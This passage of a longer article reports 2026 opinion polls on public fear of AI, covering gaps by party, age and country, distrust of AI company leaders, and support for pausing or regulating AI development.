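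The gap between the parties was smaller when pollsters asked whether AI might destroy humanity. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. According to the full breakdown in Blaze News (2026), 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain, and the difference came mainly from those who saw a significant risk (26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters). A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks in general were very serious. Trump voters seem to have been more willing to say that AI might destroy humanity than to call its risks very serious, perhaps because the YouGov question reminded them more of the political argument over regulation.

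### Age and country

Young Americans have turned against AI faster than older Americans. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were also more concerned than those over 60 about how fast AI is developing. But around 1 June, 45% of adults under 45 told YouGov that AI would have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 31% of older adults. These findings are compatible if many younger people expect AI to be useful to them but bad for everybody else. CBS News, however, found that neither age nor party made much difference to people's views.

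The research firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online between 3 and 6 November and asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Russian news reports said that more than 60% called them justified, but the published figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. The share calling them justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. Respondents could call the fears justified without sharing them, so the results don't directly measure how many people are worried.

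Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru reports that 50.8% of people in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany saw a risk of destruction. This must be a mistake, because the American figure is far below the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk and matches the 48% who wanted to pause development. If the figures show support for a pause, the highest and lowest are less than six points apart. The poll covered about 2,000 people in each country, so a gap of three points could be chance. Britain and Germany probably do differ, but Britain, Canada and France may not. Spaniards were the least worried, with 39.8% in favour of continuing development.

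The differences are much wider on people's feelings about AI products. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that in a 32-country survey, 62% of Britons said such products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%. Only 29% were excited by them, down eight points from 2025 and well below the 51% average. Ipsos groups Britain with other anxious English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. People there may have heard more of the warnings, most of which were in English, but Britons were also less impressed with AI itself, with only 35% saying it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past few years.

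### More afraid of people than of machines

Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. No pollster asked why, but the most likely reason is that misuse is more familiar. Everybody has heard of swindlers, hackers and dictators and can easily imagine them with better tools, while most people know the idea of an AI acting alone only from films.

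People had to choose one answer, so the result does not show that most Americans dismiss the danger of AI acting alone. Somebody who was very worried about both dangers would appear in only one column. Still, at most 33% of Americans could have been both concerned about human survival and more worried about autonomous AI than about misuse. That is 45% of the 73% who said they were concerned, so the fear that Coxon and Hubinger expressed, of a superintelligence that nobody controls, was probably the main worry of a minority of that group.

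### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, a fear these leaders had voiced themselves, at least 47% must have held both views (73 + 74 − 100).

People can accept that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are sincere about the danger of AI and still doubt that they will put safety before profit. If the director of a chemical plant admits that it might explode, his neighbours have good reason to believe him, because the admission makes him look bad, but it gives them no reason to trust him with the plant. The Politico poll supports this. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought that the warnings were marketing.

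It is also possible that most people's fear did not come from the leaders. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". He did not mention any executives. Distrust of businesses was not new either. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly had already fallen from 31% to 27% over the year, and from 30% to 20% among those under 30.

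### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Support for restraining AI was broad, but the share of people who wanted a halt depended on the choices pollsters offered. When Politico offered two positions, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Many who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

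Britons held similar views. Opinium found that 37% wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. It also found that 69% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less.

Trump and Harris voters disagreed more about what to do than about whether there was a danger. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. Rules that did not require a halt were far more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

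In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the reason Trump gave for not slowing AI down. Although 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better.
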